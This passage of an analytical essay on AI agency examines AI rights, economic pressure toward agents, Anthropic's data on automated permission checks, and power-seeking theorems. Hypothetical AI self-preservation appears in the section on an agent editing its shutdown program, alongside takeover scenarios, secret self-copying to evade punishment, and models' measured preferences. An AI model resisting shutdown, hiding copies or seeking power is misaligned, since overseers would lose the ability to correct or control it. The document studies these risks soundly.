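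Whether this works depends on what the AI is short of. If it is short of computer chips, hiring people lets it use more of its chips for mathematics. If it is short of energy, people are a burden because they need energy to live. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would want to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". Even when people do have a comparative advantage, the theory shows only that some wage would benefit both sides, not that people could live on it.

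### When the AIs are much stronger

Rights would make little difference to weak AIs, which people can control anyway, and none to AIs that could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing. Salib and Goldstein think there is a wide range between these extremes, because war destroys things that both sides want.

They give an example in which war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. War is then worth 40% of the total to each side, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 40%. Now suppose the AIs have a 95% chance of winning. War is then worth 76% to them and 4% to people. Both sides would still do better with a peaceful division that gives people between 4% and 24%, so peace could leave people with very little.

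### Rights for agents with the wrong goals

Rights might help a misaligned system reach that position. People have an advantage over AI agents partly because agents own nothing, and granting them rights would give that advantage away. An AI could trade honestly for years, buy more computing power, and attack when it no longer needed human labour.

Salib and Goldstein accept that this could make a conflict worse, since people might have won an earlier one. But they argue that the conflict would happen anyway without rights, so rights would at worst delay it. That argument depends heavily on conflict being almost certain without rights. If developers can make most agents safe, or if agents have no goals of their own, the proposal would give wealth to AI systems for no good reason.

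To limit the danger, they would attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs from improving their own abilities without human oversight, or from buying weapons or political influence. It could also require them to report how they use computing power. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped an AI escape control, even if the violation had not yet caused harm.

People might also be unable to take the rights back. Salib and Goldstein expect a failed AI takeover to frighten people into uniting. That is plausible after a sudden attack, but less so if AIs had gradually become the employers and creditors of the people who would have to act against them. Chai and Railton imagine AI assistants that acquire resources and operate without human control, and ask whether human dominance might fade.

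But they doubt that refusing agents any independent standing would be safer in the long run, because people could hardly expect such agents to keep cooperating. They also think agents would have their own reasons to support rules against domination, since one all-powerful AI would threaten other AIs as well as people. This is reason for hope if agents have different goals, but copies of a single model might welcome that model's rise to power.

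### Punishing something that can copy itself

Copying also makes punishment harder. The threat of deletion by a court may not deter an agent that cares only about its goal, as long as another copy would keep pursuing it. Salib and Goldstein suggest that copies that have identical goals and can coordinate are best understood as a single decision-maker. A fine could deter such a group by taking money or computing power that all the copies would have used. But the court would have to know which accounts and computers belonged to the group, and a copy hidden elsewhere could keep working.

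Salib and Goldstein admit that if AIs could easily coordinate with many copies of themselves, contract and property rights might no longer give them a reason to keep the peace. They would therefore deny AIs any right to reproduce. But their proposal concerns AIs that people cannot reliably control, so the ban would depend largely on the AIs' fear of losing their property and trade. An AI that copied itself in secret would lose neither until someone found out.

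## Whether usefulness turns tools into agents

People would have less need to govern AI agents if they could do everything they wanted with AI tools. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that they can't, because agents have two advantages. An agent can act without waiting for a person, which makes it worth more to its owner. It can also choose its own data, calculations and experiments, which makes it more capable. The first advantage is economic and the second is technical, so evidence for one may be only weak evidence for the other.

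### The cost of waiting for a person

Branwen thinks customers want results more than advice. A driver wants directions only as a way to arrive. A trader would rather have the profit than excellent advice about a price that will last a few microseconds. A tool leaves the last step to a person, and many people would pay to have that step done for them.

That step can also hold up everything else. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. Suppose a job takes an hour, half of it for software to do the work and half for a person to check it. If the software becomes 100 times faster, the job still takes just over 30 minutes, and the person now accounts for 99% of that. In general, if the person takes a fraction h of the original time and the software becomes s times faster, the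 whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

which can never exceed 1/h. Every improvement in the AI therefore increases what a company could gain by removing the person. Branwen adds that a company might accept an AI that is worse than the person in other respects if it is much faster or cheaper.

People also make mistakes when they work with programs. In advanced chess, where each player is a human working with a program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the programs proposed moves and the humans chose among them. According to Branwen, from around 2007 human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse. He expects other work to follow this pattern, because people who mostly approve a machine's choices lose the skill needed to correct them.

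This pressure is weaker when other steps slow the job down. A program that screens possible drugs gains almost nothing by skipping a chemist's review, because the clinical trials take years anyway. Also, unlike in chess, where nobody disputes the goal, someone who oversees a hospital's budget often decides what counts as success. Branwen accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents in some places, but he thinks the pressure will always exist.

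### Why choosing might make a system more capable

The technical half of Branwen's argument starts from the fact that some data are much more informative than others. Suppose a program has to find the temperature, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a material fails. It will need roughly a thousand tests to find the answer to within a degree if someone else picks the test temperatures at random, but only ten if it picks each one itself, starting at 500 and halving the range every time. Branwen cites a theoretical result with this pattern, though he notes that it concerns a toy problem.

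For some skills, a fixed set of data may contain nothing useful. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip an object, so a million recorded movements might include no successful grip. An agent can instead try its best guess, see how close it came and try again. AlphaGo first reached the level of a professional by learning to predict the moves in human games. It became superhuman only by playing against itself and reaching positions that were not in those games.

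Branwen also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent that only reports its conclusions is a tool, so an agent can always behave as one when acting would not help. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. He concedes that systems that make more of their own choices are harder to build and can need far more computing power to train.

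Much of Branwen's evidence concerns choices inside the system. For example, modern language models use a method called attention to give more weight to the relevant parts of a text. This is a choice in Branwen's sense, but it changes nothing in the outside world, and a system that only chose which words to examine would still be a tool. The evidence therefore shows that selective learning works better, but it doesn't show that a capable system has to send emails or spend money.

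A system can also learn as an agent and then work as a tool. A developer could train a Go program by letting it play millions of games, then sell it as an adviser that suggests moves to human players. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that this separation would hold for more general systems. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that AI systems become more driven and more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. Longer and harder tasks require more initiative, so training on them rewards initiative. If they are right, such a system could still plan like an agent after a developer removed its ability to act.

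### When the best plan is to use the planner

In *Tools want to become agents*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong reaches a similar conclusion. He imagines asking a planning tool how best to achieve some goal with its owner's resources. A good plan makes full use of the most effective resources, and one of these is the AI itself. So for almost any goal, the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and this plan gets better as the tool gets smarter.

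The plan could make the tool an agent without this being explicit. It might be a complicated scheme that happens to have this effect, or one in which people consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice. Armstrong thinks a tool could even have reason to hide this part of the plan, depending on the preferences its developers gave it.

In the comments, a commenter objected that a tool told to do something and then stop would not create an agent to carry on, because that would disobey the order to stop. Armstrong answered that a tool told to suggest a plan and stop can still suggest one that turns it into an agent. The commenter then argued that a tool told to make a million paperclips and stop would not become an agent that goes on making them. Armstrong replied that this assumed the problem of limiting an AI's impact had already been solved. The commenter saw no problem to solve,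 since Google Maps does not send people to Timbuktu when they ask for the way to Tunbridge Wells. Armstrong acknowledged that he had shown his conclusion only for a toy setup, and that working out how far it applies to real systems was a much longer project.

Despite its title, Armstrong's argument does not require a tool to want anything. If a manager asks a planning tool how to process 10,000 invoices by Friday, the honest answer may well be to let the AI process them. The manager would still have to agree, but probably would because the plan is cheap. The manager could also ask only for plans that people carry out, and accept a slower one. Unless the tool conceals something, Armstrong's argument therefore depends on the same economic pressure as Branwen's.

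| Step in the argument | Kind | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Customers prefer results to advice | Economic | The customer wants to make the decision |
| A person slows the work down | Economic | Something else, such as a clinical trial, is slower |
| Choosing data and experiments improves learning | Technical | Good enough data already exist |
| The best agent at least equals the best tool | Technical | The agent can't learn when to leave things alone |
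| The best plan uses the planner as an agent | Technical | The user rules out such plans |
| Somebody adopts that plan | Economic | Laws or the risk of disaster make it too costly |

### How much freedom programmers give their agents

The economic steps are easier to test, because millions of people now decide every day how much to leave to AI. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on two sets of data. In the first, researchers could follow whole sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The second is a sample of nearly a million individual actions by agents that thousands of customers had built on Anthropic's models.

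Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed. But the longest turns, the top one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. They became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. The growth was smooth even when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks users were also learning to trust the agent with larger jobs. It concludes that its models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them.

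At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned off all these requests in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and intervening when something went wrong.

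Some of this change may have other causes. New users start with the default setting and may take time to find the alternative, and people who dislike delegating may quit long before their 750th session. Still, the customers' own agents show a similar pattern. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, where checking each step takes the most effort.

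People have kept more control over an agent's goals than over its methods. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the user made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, with about twelve for users who knew the subject well and about five for novices. The people best able to judge the work left more of it to the agent, which suggests that delegation is not mainly a sign of ignorance.

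### The experiment with approval prompts

In August 2026 Anthropic stopped asking most individual and team subscribers to approve each action in Claude Code. By default, an automated check now reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed at systems other than the user's. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic gives its reasons in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

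Users had been approving 97% of the permission requests. Most requests were probably harmless, but the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before starting work, so they were capable of refusing. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

To find out how well people review commands, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 (89%). The check caught 800 that testers had approved, the testers caught 6 that the check had missed, and 110 would have got past both.

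The testers also got worse as a session went on, catching about 17% of dangerous commands early but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's performance stayed the same.

Anthropic was defending its own product, which customers can use more heavily when it interrupts them less. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than programmers on a real project. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose the setting themselves and may have used the two settings for different work.

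Even if the true gap is much smaller, the result weakens the usual argument for accepting the delay that a human check causes. The automated check missed 116 commands by itself and would have missed 110 with the testers' help, so they added almost nothing, whereas Branwen's chess players added something until the programs overtook them. Narayanan and Kapoor also seem right to warn that people who must approve everything stop checking.

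The experiment, though, concerns only one kind of oversight, in which a person faces a long series of small technical requests. Users rejected 39% of plans, which suggests that they pay more attention when there are fewer decisions and each one matters to them. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems. In October it announced that the automated check would become the default in most of its other apps.

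### Agents for everyone else

Companies are now selling agents to people who do not write software. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes Muse, launched in September, as an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals". According to Constantin's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (2026), Muse books, buys and negotiates for its users, working on a separate virtual computer for each of them. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half.

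In the same month, OpenAI launched its own agents, called Dots, for subscribers paying $100 a month. They can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that on 2 December OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20, and to Europe. In an earlier article, *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'*, Forlini (2026) writes that Muse's success convinced the industry that such agents were the next step for AI. Branwen had this kind of competition in mind, in which one company's agent gives its rivals a reason to build their own.

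The number of accounts does not show how much people let these agents do. Someone may set up Muse, ask it for restaurant suggestions and never allow it to book a table.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is a better measure of what agents could replace. It tracks how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals whom clients had paid to do them. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and reported that it scored 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

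A tool cannot do these projects without a person to carry out its suggestions, so the index roughly measures what a client could save by using an agent. Almost nobody would have hired an agent that scored 2.5%. One that scores 41.3% still falls short on most projects, so a client has to check every result unless the good ones are easy to recognize. A client who can judge a finished logo or spreadsheet at a glance could let the agent try first and pay a freelancer only when it fails.

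### Where agents have spread slowly

Outside software, the evidence for strong pressure is thinner. Software accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's February study, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* treated this as the study's main finding. The figure somewhat exaggerates the concentration because the researchers counted actions instead of jobs, and programming agents take many small actions.

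Programming is also unusually easy to delegate. People can run a program to see whether it works, and can often undo a bad change. Checking a legal opinion or a diagnosis may take as much expertise as producing one, so an agent saves less of the expert's time. This could keep agents out of such fields for years, or only until they become reliable enough for people to stop checking. Delegation already seems to be spreading beyond programming, even within Claude Code, where writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20% of sessions in the seven months to April 2026.

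Agents are also expensive to run. In November 2026 Elon Musk called the cost of Grok Bot, a personal agent from his company SpaceX, "unsustainably high relative to revenue" and suggested that the company was cutting each user's computing power. The product had 800,000 paid weekly users by then, according to *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026), so lack of demand was not the problem. Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, admitted the same week that Dots needed a lot of computing power and that cheaper access would require an efficiency breakthrough.

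A month later OpenAI announced the $20 version. The company had begun sending easier tasks to smaller models, and its new GPT-6.2 Sol cost about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. High costs can delay the move to agents, but they seem a poor reason to expect it won't happen. The companies could still run out of money before then, because agents that run constantly use more computing power as people find more for them to do.

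Businesses have also been disappointed with AI agents. In June 2025, the research firm Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear benefits and poor control of risks. At the time, the best agents could do almost none of the work in the Remote Labor Index, so a company that gave up in 2025 might well try again.

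Continuing demand for tools is the more lasting counter-evidence. Drexler, whose *Reframing Superintelligence* Branwen lists as the opposing view, expected narrow systems to win economically despite the benefits of agency. Google Maps remains popular even though it doesn't drive the car. ChatGPT's voice mode had 250 million weekly users in November 2026, Fry said, many times the number who had tried Muse, though Muse was new and available in only two countries. A tool is enough when the person only wants an answer, such as a translated letter, or can act on the answer in a moment. A tool may also be the better product when a professional has to take responsibility for the decision, as a doctor does after a program flags a shadow on an X-ray.

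Agents can therefore spread very widely without replacing tools. The continued use of tools does little to weaken the argument that AI adds new actors to the world, because that argument depends on there being many capable agents, whether or not tools persist.

### What would show that people can resist the pressure

Law and custom can evidently keep people in charge of a process long after a machine can do most of it. Branwen writes that human error now causes the overwhelming majority of airline accidents and that it is unclear whether pilots make flights safer. Airlines still employ them, because regulators require it and passengers expect it. The example applies only partly to AI, because a pilot adds little to the cost of a flight and does not slow it down, while a person who approves every step of a programming job may take up most of the time.

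Slow adoption would be weak evidence that customers resist agents as long as agents were costly or unreliable. It would be better evidence if most customers in a field kept using tools for years even though agents there were cheap, legal and clearly competent. Anthropic's measurements could help detect this. If the share of sessions without any human approval levelled off while the models kept improving, users would be keeping control that they could profitably give up.

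A rule requiring human approval would help only if people actually reviewed what they approved. Independent researchers could repeat the experiment with planted commands, using people who were working on their own projects and saw a few important requests instead of hundreds of trivial ones. If participants caught most of the dangerous commands, companies could keep people in charge of important decisions with a modest delay. If they caught 13.6% again, the rule would slow the agents down without making them much safer.

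Branwen's technical claim needs a different test, because customers could prefer agents even if agents were no more intelligent. The strongest evidence against the claim would be a non-agentic system, such as Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, that answered hard scientific questions as well as the best agents with a similar amount of computing power. If the system needed ten times as much computing power to match them, agency would still not be necessary for intelligence, but a company that chose the safer design would have to pay more than its rivals.

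## Whether AI agents have goals of their own

Grace's argument about new actors requires at least some AI agents to have goals of their own. Widespread use of agents would not be enough, because they could still pursue only the tasks people give them. Some writers argue from theory that capable agents will tend to have their own goals and to seek power because of them. Others look for signs of such goals in the choices that language models make.

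### The money pump

Suppose a trading agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a pear, and a pear to an apple, and will pay one cent to swap any fruit for one it prefers. It starts with an apple. A dealer offers it a pear for the apple and a cent, then a banana for the pear and a cent, then the original apple for the banana and a cent. The agent accepts every offer and ends up with the same apple and three cents less. Philosophers call this a money pump, and after 1,000 rounds the agent has lost $30.

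An agent can protect itself by ranking the fruits consistently. If it also ranks gambles consistently, as defined by the axioms of expected utility theory, it chooses as if it had given each outcome a number and always took the option with the highest average. If an apple gets 10, a banana 6 and a pear 0, an even chance of an apple or a pear averages 5, so the agent would rather have the banana. Arguments that an agent should choose this way to avoid losing things it values are called coherence arguments.

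Coherence arguments don't establish what an agent values. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has objected that any behaviour gets the highest possible score under some set of values. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates his point with a creature that only twitches on the ground. If it assigns 1 to making exactly the twitches it makes and 0 to everything else, it is perfectly coherent. Even the fruit trader may have lost nothing it cared about if it wanted the series of swaps itself. Similarly, a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and back ends up where she started, but she hasn't been cheated.

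An agent that always picks the option labelled "A" is coherent too, but it doesn't steer the world towards anything. It has no reason to collect money or stop people from switching it off. So the coherence arguments alone don't establish that an advanced AI system will try to bring about particular states of the world.

Grace agrees that they can't prove this, but she thinks they make it more likely. Whether an agent is coherent depends on what goes on inside it as well as on what it does. She compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is enjoying a chat, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably move once the couple agrees.

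Her example for AI is an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for something no better than the $5 membership. Perhaps the assistant wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it was trying to get a good membership at a low price, and weighed quality and price differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change. Its developer also has a reason to change it, and a rival assistant that wastes less money may take its customers.

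Grace expects such repairs to reduce an agent's internal conflict while leaving its preferences mostly unchanged, so the agent would pursue those preferences more effectively. A company gets less done under three rotating chief executives who undo each other's work than it would under any one of them.

Grace doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still make inconsistent choices between gambles. An agent's attempts to fix its inconsistencies can also fail. In her 2022 essay, she imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, rates bananas equal to oranges, prefers oranges to pears and prefers pears to apples. It notices a conflict between oranges and pears and lowers its rating of oranges to match pears, but its preferences still run in a circle. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior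 of advanced AI?* (2021) likewise concludes only that there is some pressure towards coherence, and arguably towards goal-directedness, in systems that are already slightly goal-directed. That conclusion doesn't explain where the slight goal-directedness comes from.

### Do long tasks require wanting?

Nate Soares argues that skill at long tasks and something like wanting are nearly the same thing. He uses "wanting" to describe behaviour and makes no claim about feelings. In this sense, a system wants an outcome if it keeps steering towards it from many starting points and past many obstacles. Anyone running a large engineering project has to keep working towards the same goal each time a supplier fails or a design doesn't work, and an AI system that can complete such a project must be able to do the same.

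This is hard to deny, but it shows only that a capable agent will be goal-directed while it works. Its goal could come from the operator's instructions and end when the job does. Similarly, a builder who overcomes every obstacle to finishing a bridge does not usually start another one without being asked.

Soares also thinks, like Ngo, that the target may differ from what training rewarded. Human desires for food, warmth and admiration once led people to have many descendants, but people with those same desires invented contraception. An AI system with an unintended target would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle to reaching that target. This second claim, if true, would mean that an agent has goals of its own, but Soares admits that he offers even less argument for it than for the first.

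Grace replies that an agent can be useful without pursuing its goals zealously. AI Impacts gives the horse as an example of an animal that is valuable without being zealous. Grace also describes a scale of thermostats. The simplest turns the heating on and off, and a better one also opens and closes the windows. Far along the scale is a system that pays for research, influences the local culture and builds a mining empire, all to keep one room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. No real system can maximise anything perfectly, because the calculation is too large, so every agent falls short of the far end. Grace calls such agents pseudo-agents.

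Customers may not want to go far along this scale. *Will AI end everything* gives the example of a wedding planner, who should choose the flowers and the music but shouldn't try to mend the family's quarrels to improve the seating plan. Employers also tend to prefer staff who predictably follow the rules over staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. If extreme agents are as hard to control as critics fear, their owners will suffer some of the damage and so have a reason to buy less extreme ones. Grace adds that owners would still buy more agency than is good for society, because other people would suffer the rest of the damage.

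A reader of her 2022 essay objected that competition would push the other way, because an AI told to accumulate money will earn more than one told to behave like a human investor. That is plausible in finance, where profit is easy to measure and a small advantage is worth a lot, but less so in wedding planning.

Soares and Grace disagree less than they seem to. An agent can be persistent and still consider only a narrow range of solutions. The planner may ring forty florists before giving up, yet never consider the family quarrel part of the job. Soares's argument supports persistence, but the fear of a takeover also requires an agent to consider any means, and to care about results far enough in the future to make a takeover worthwhile. A player who cares only about winning a timed chess game has no reason to spend that time raising money for better chess research.

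Grace once wanted a US green card and did not try to take over the world to get it. She thinks if she had been cleverer, she would have found a quicker way to get it, not a more ambitious one. But she also sees a weakness in relying on agents having short-term goals, because if a few have long-term goals, those are the ones that will still be accumulating resources in 50 years.

### Power as a means to almost anything

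The thesis of instrumental convergence is meant to explain why agents with harmless-sounding goals might still seek power. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2012 version, certain intermediate goals would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

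- Power would help an agent achieve many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents would pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

He argues that the case for an existential catastrophe depends on the last of these, which is much stronger than the others. Like Carlsmith, he points out that an agent can find something useful and still have scruples about taking it.

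Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents will seek power. The most influential proof is by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), whose model Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains in detail. An agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. It values a reward one step later at γ times as much, where γ is less than 1. The power of a state s is

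Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the most reward an agent starting from s could collect, R(s) is the reward for s, and E is an average over the rewards the agent might have. A state therefore has a lot of power if an agent there could do well whichever of those rewards it had. The fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

A small example shows how the proof works. An agent can go to any of four states and must then stay there. It is running in three of them and shut down in the fourth. If the states are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, there are 24 possible orders, and shutdown is worth the most in only 6. The agent would therefore avoid shutdown in three quarters of the orders. If there were 99 running states instead of three, it would avoid shutdown in 99% of the orders.

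Turner and colleagues prove that when one of two actions leads to a region with more options, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards favour that action as favour the other. They assume that the agent acts optimally and can't reach either region by another route. They also conjecture that optimal agents who care enough about the future will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

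### Thorstad's objections

One of Thorstad's objections replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might count sheep. Suppose there are 97 such states and three outside. By the same method of counting, 97% of the ways to shuffle the rewards now favour Dreamland. If this method predicts behaviour well, people could make agents safe by offering them enough harmless states. If it doesn't, because a sensible agent would see that the Dreamland states are much alike, then it was a poor reason to expect agents to resist shutdown.

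He also doubts that shuffled rewards are much evidence about the agents people will build. For example, he values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, but this doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options makes most shuffles favour a crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one. An AI system's values come from training, which the proof doesn't model.

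"Power" in these proofs also means only being well placed to achieve one's goals, so an agent that wants to save the whales or benefit humanity would seek it too. Thorstad cites Dmitri Gallow, who finds that if one assumes little about an agent's designers, only a few intermediate goals follow, such as keeping options open and preserving one's present goals. Gallow argues that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, because it could leave fewer agents to interact with.

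An earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2015) gets closer to the feared result. It divides the universe into regions, and a superintelligent agent adds up the value it gets from each. The agent is willing to drain resources from a region it is indifferent to. People living there would be in great danger, but only because the agent already didn't care about them. Thorstad objects that many of the proofs consider agents without much moral understanding or motivation, and that this assumption needs an argument.

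In the 2026 paper, Thorstad also examines the informal argument that training will give AI agents bad values. Training does go wrong in small systems. One agent, rewarded for having few dry tomatoes in view, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys it didn't need when keys were plentiful. Thorstad replies that these systems were very simple, and that broad training should make such errors rarer and less extreme. He asked GPT-4o to suppose it were a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone alive with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons.

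That answer shows the model understood the problem, but it is much weaker evidence of what an agent would do several hundred steps into a real project. The key collector is also more worrying than Thorstad allows. Its error was harmless, but collecting keys was an aim nobody had intended, and it appeared only when the surroundings changed.

Thorstad concludes that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes a version strong enough to support the argument for catastrophe. He is right about the proofs. But he asks for a claim about a wide range of agents, whereas the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* requires only that some deployed systems seek power on a large scale. To find out whether a particular model is one of them, a developer would have to test it, since a theorem about most possible rewards would be little help.

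### Preferences in language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models for the kind of coherence the fruit trader lacks. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question and swapped the order of the options, because a model may favour whichever comes first.

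They then fitted a statistical model to the answers. It gives each outcome an average value μ and a variance σ², and predicts that the language model will choose x over y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average value of 1 and y of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. A good fit means that a single scale of values accounts for most of the choices.

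The fit improved as models became larger. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for circular preferences among sets of three outcomes. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of these sets were circular, compared with the quarter expected if a model chose at random.

Other tests suggest that the models are doing more than giving consistent answers. Larger models valued a gamble at close to the average value of its possible results, even when they had to work out the odds themselves. For example, they rated a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election at roughly the average of their ratings for the individual candidates. They also valued some situations as means to an end, rating them more highly if they were likely to lead to a good result. This pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic odds. A simple program could also predict a model's preferences from its internal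 activity, more accurately for larger models.

When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option they had valued most highly in over 60% of cases. So their preferences carried over to a different kind of question, but far from perfectly.

Some of the preferences were ugly. To compare them, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for the value of N units of each good:

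U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

If two goods both have an a of 1 and their values of b differ by 2.3, ten units of the good with the lower b are worth one unit of the other, because ln(10) is about 2.3. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If asked directly, the model might deny preferring one country's people to another's.

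The results on power and self-preservation were mixed. Models showed a moderate preference for outcomes that would give an AI non-coercive power, and this preference did not vary with model size. Larger models tended to strongly oppose gaining power by force, though a few capable ones did not. Larger models were also more averse to having their preferences reversed in the future, especially their strong preferences. Mazeika and colleagues say this aversion does not show that models actively resist changes to their values.

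They nevertheless conclude that value systems have emerged in AI in a meaningful sense. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that a large model's stated choices form a consistent ranking and so are not random. Shah's objection still applies, because a system can rank outcomes consistently and do nothing to bring them about. In these experiments the models only chose between descriptions, so choosing to save a painting didn't require them to do anything to save it.

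It is also unclear whose preferences the answers express. A language model can't keep a parrot, so when it answers that it would like one, it may be responding as a person in its training text would. Larger models had more similar rankings, even across model families, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect overlapping training data is the cause. The rankings could be similar because the models share values or because they have learned similar things about what people tend to prefer.

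Training can also change the preferences. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly, using profiles drawn from US census data, and trained a model to adopt the assembly's preferences. The model's political bias fell, including in situations that weren't part of its training. This is encouraging for developers who know which preferences to look for, but it doesn't show that the original preferences were superficial, since training might be able to change a deeply held aim too.

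### Four explanations of one act

Suppose a coding agent learns halfway through a job that its computer is about to shut down, then edits the shutdown program and finishes the job. There are at least four explanations for what an observer might call self-preservation, and each leads to different predictions.

| Explanation | Why the agent blocks the shutdown | What should stop it from doing so |
|---|---|---|
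| Persistence at the task | The job isn't finished | Letting it finish first, or telling it that shutdown takes priority |
| A role | The messages resemble a story about an AI fighting for its life | Giving it the same facts without the drama |
| A habit from training | Training rewarded it for removing whatever interrupted a program | An interruption unlike any in its training |
| A lasting aim | It aims to keep running | None of these changes, unless blocking the shutdown looks hopeless or too costly |

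Behavior that looks purposeful can come from habit alone. Grace imagines a household robot made entirely of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. With enough of these rules, the robot could reliably tidy a house without any representation of a tidy house. It would fail when something unexpected happened, whereas a system with a goal would look for another way to get the house tidy.

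An experiment could separate the four by changing one thing at a time. Testers would give an agent several unrelated jobs, such as repairing a program, planning a trip and sorting invoices. The shutdown notice would arrive before or after the agent finished. The instructions would either say that shutdown takes priority or not mention it. The messages would be dramatic or dull, and the method of shutdown would be familiar or new. That makes 16 combinations for each job, so running each combination 100 times for three jobs would take 4,800 runs. Many runs are needed because an agent that never interferes in 100 runs could still have a true interference rate of about 3%.

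The most informative addition would be to offer the agent a different model to finish the job after the shutdown. An agent that cares only about the task should accept if the other model is at least as good. An agent that aims to keep running should refuse, or find an excuse, even when refusing makes the result worse. Persistence, habit and a temporary role would all be poor explanations if the agent refused or made excuses across all three jobs, in dull messages as well as dramatic ones, and found new methods when the usual ones failed.

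A role that never ends would be harder to distinguish from an aim. Developers now train a model to have the same character in every job. If that character valued its own survival, the model would behave in this experiment just as an agent with a lasting aim would. The difference would hardly matter to anyone trying to shut the agent down, and on Dennett's view there might be no further fact about whether the agent really had the aim.

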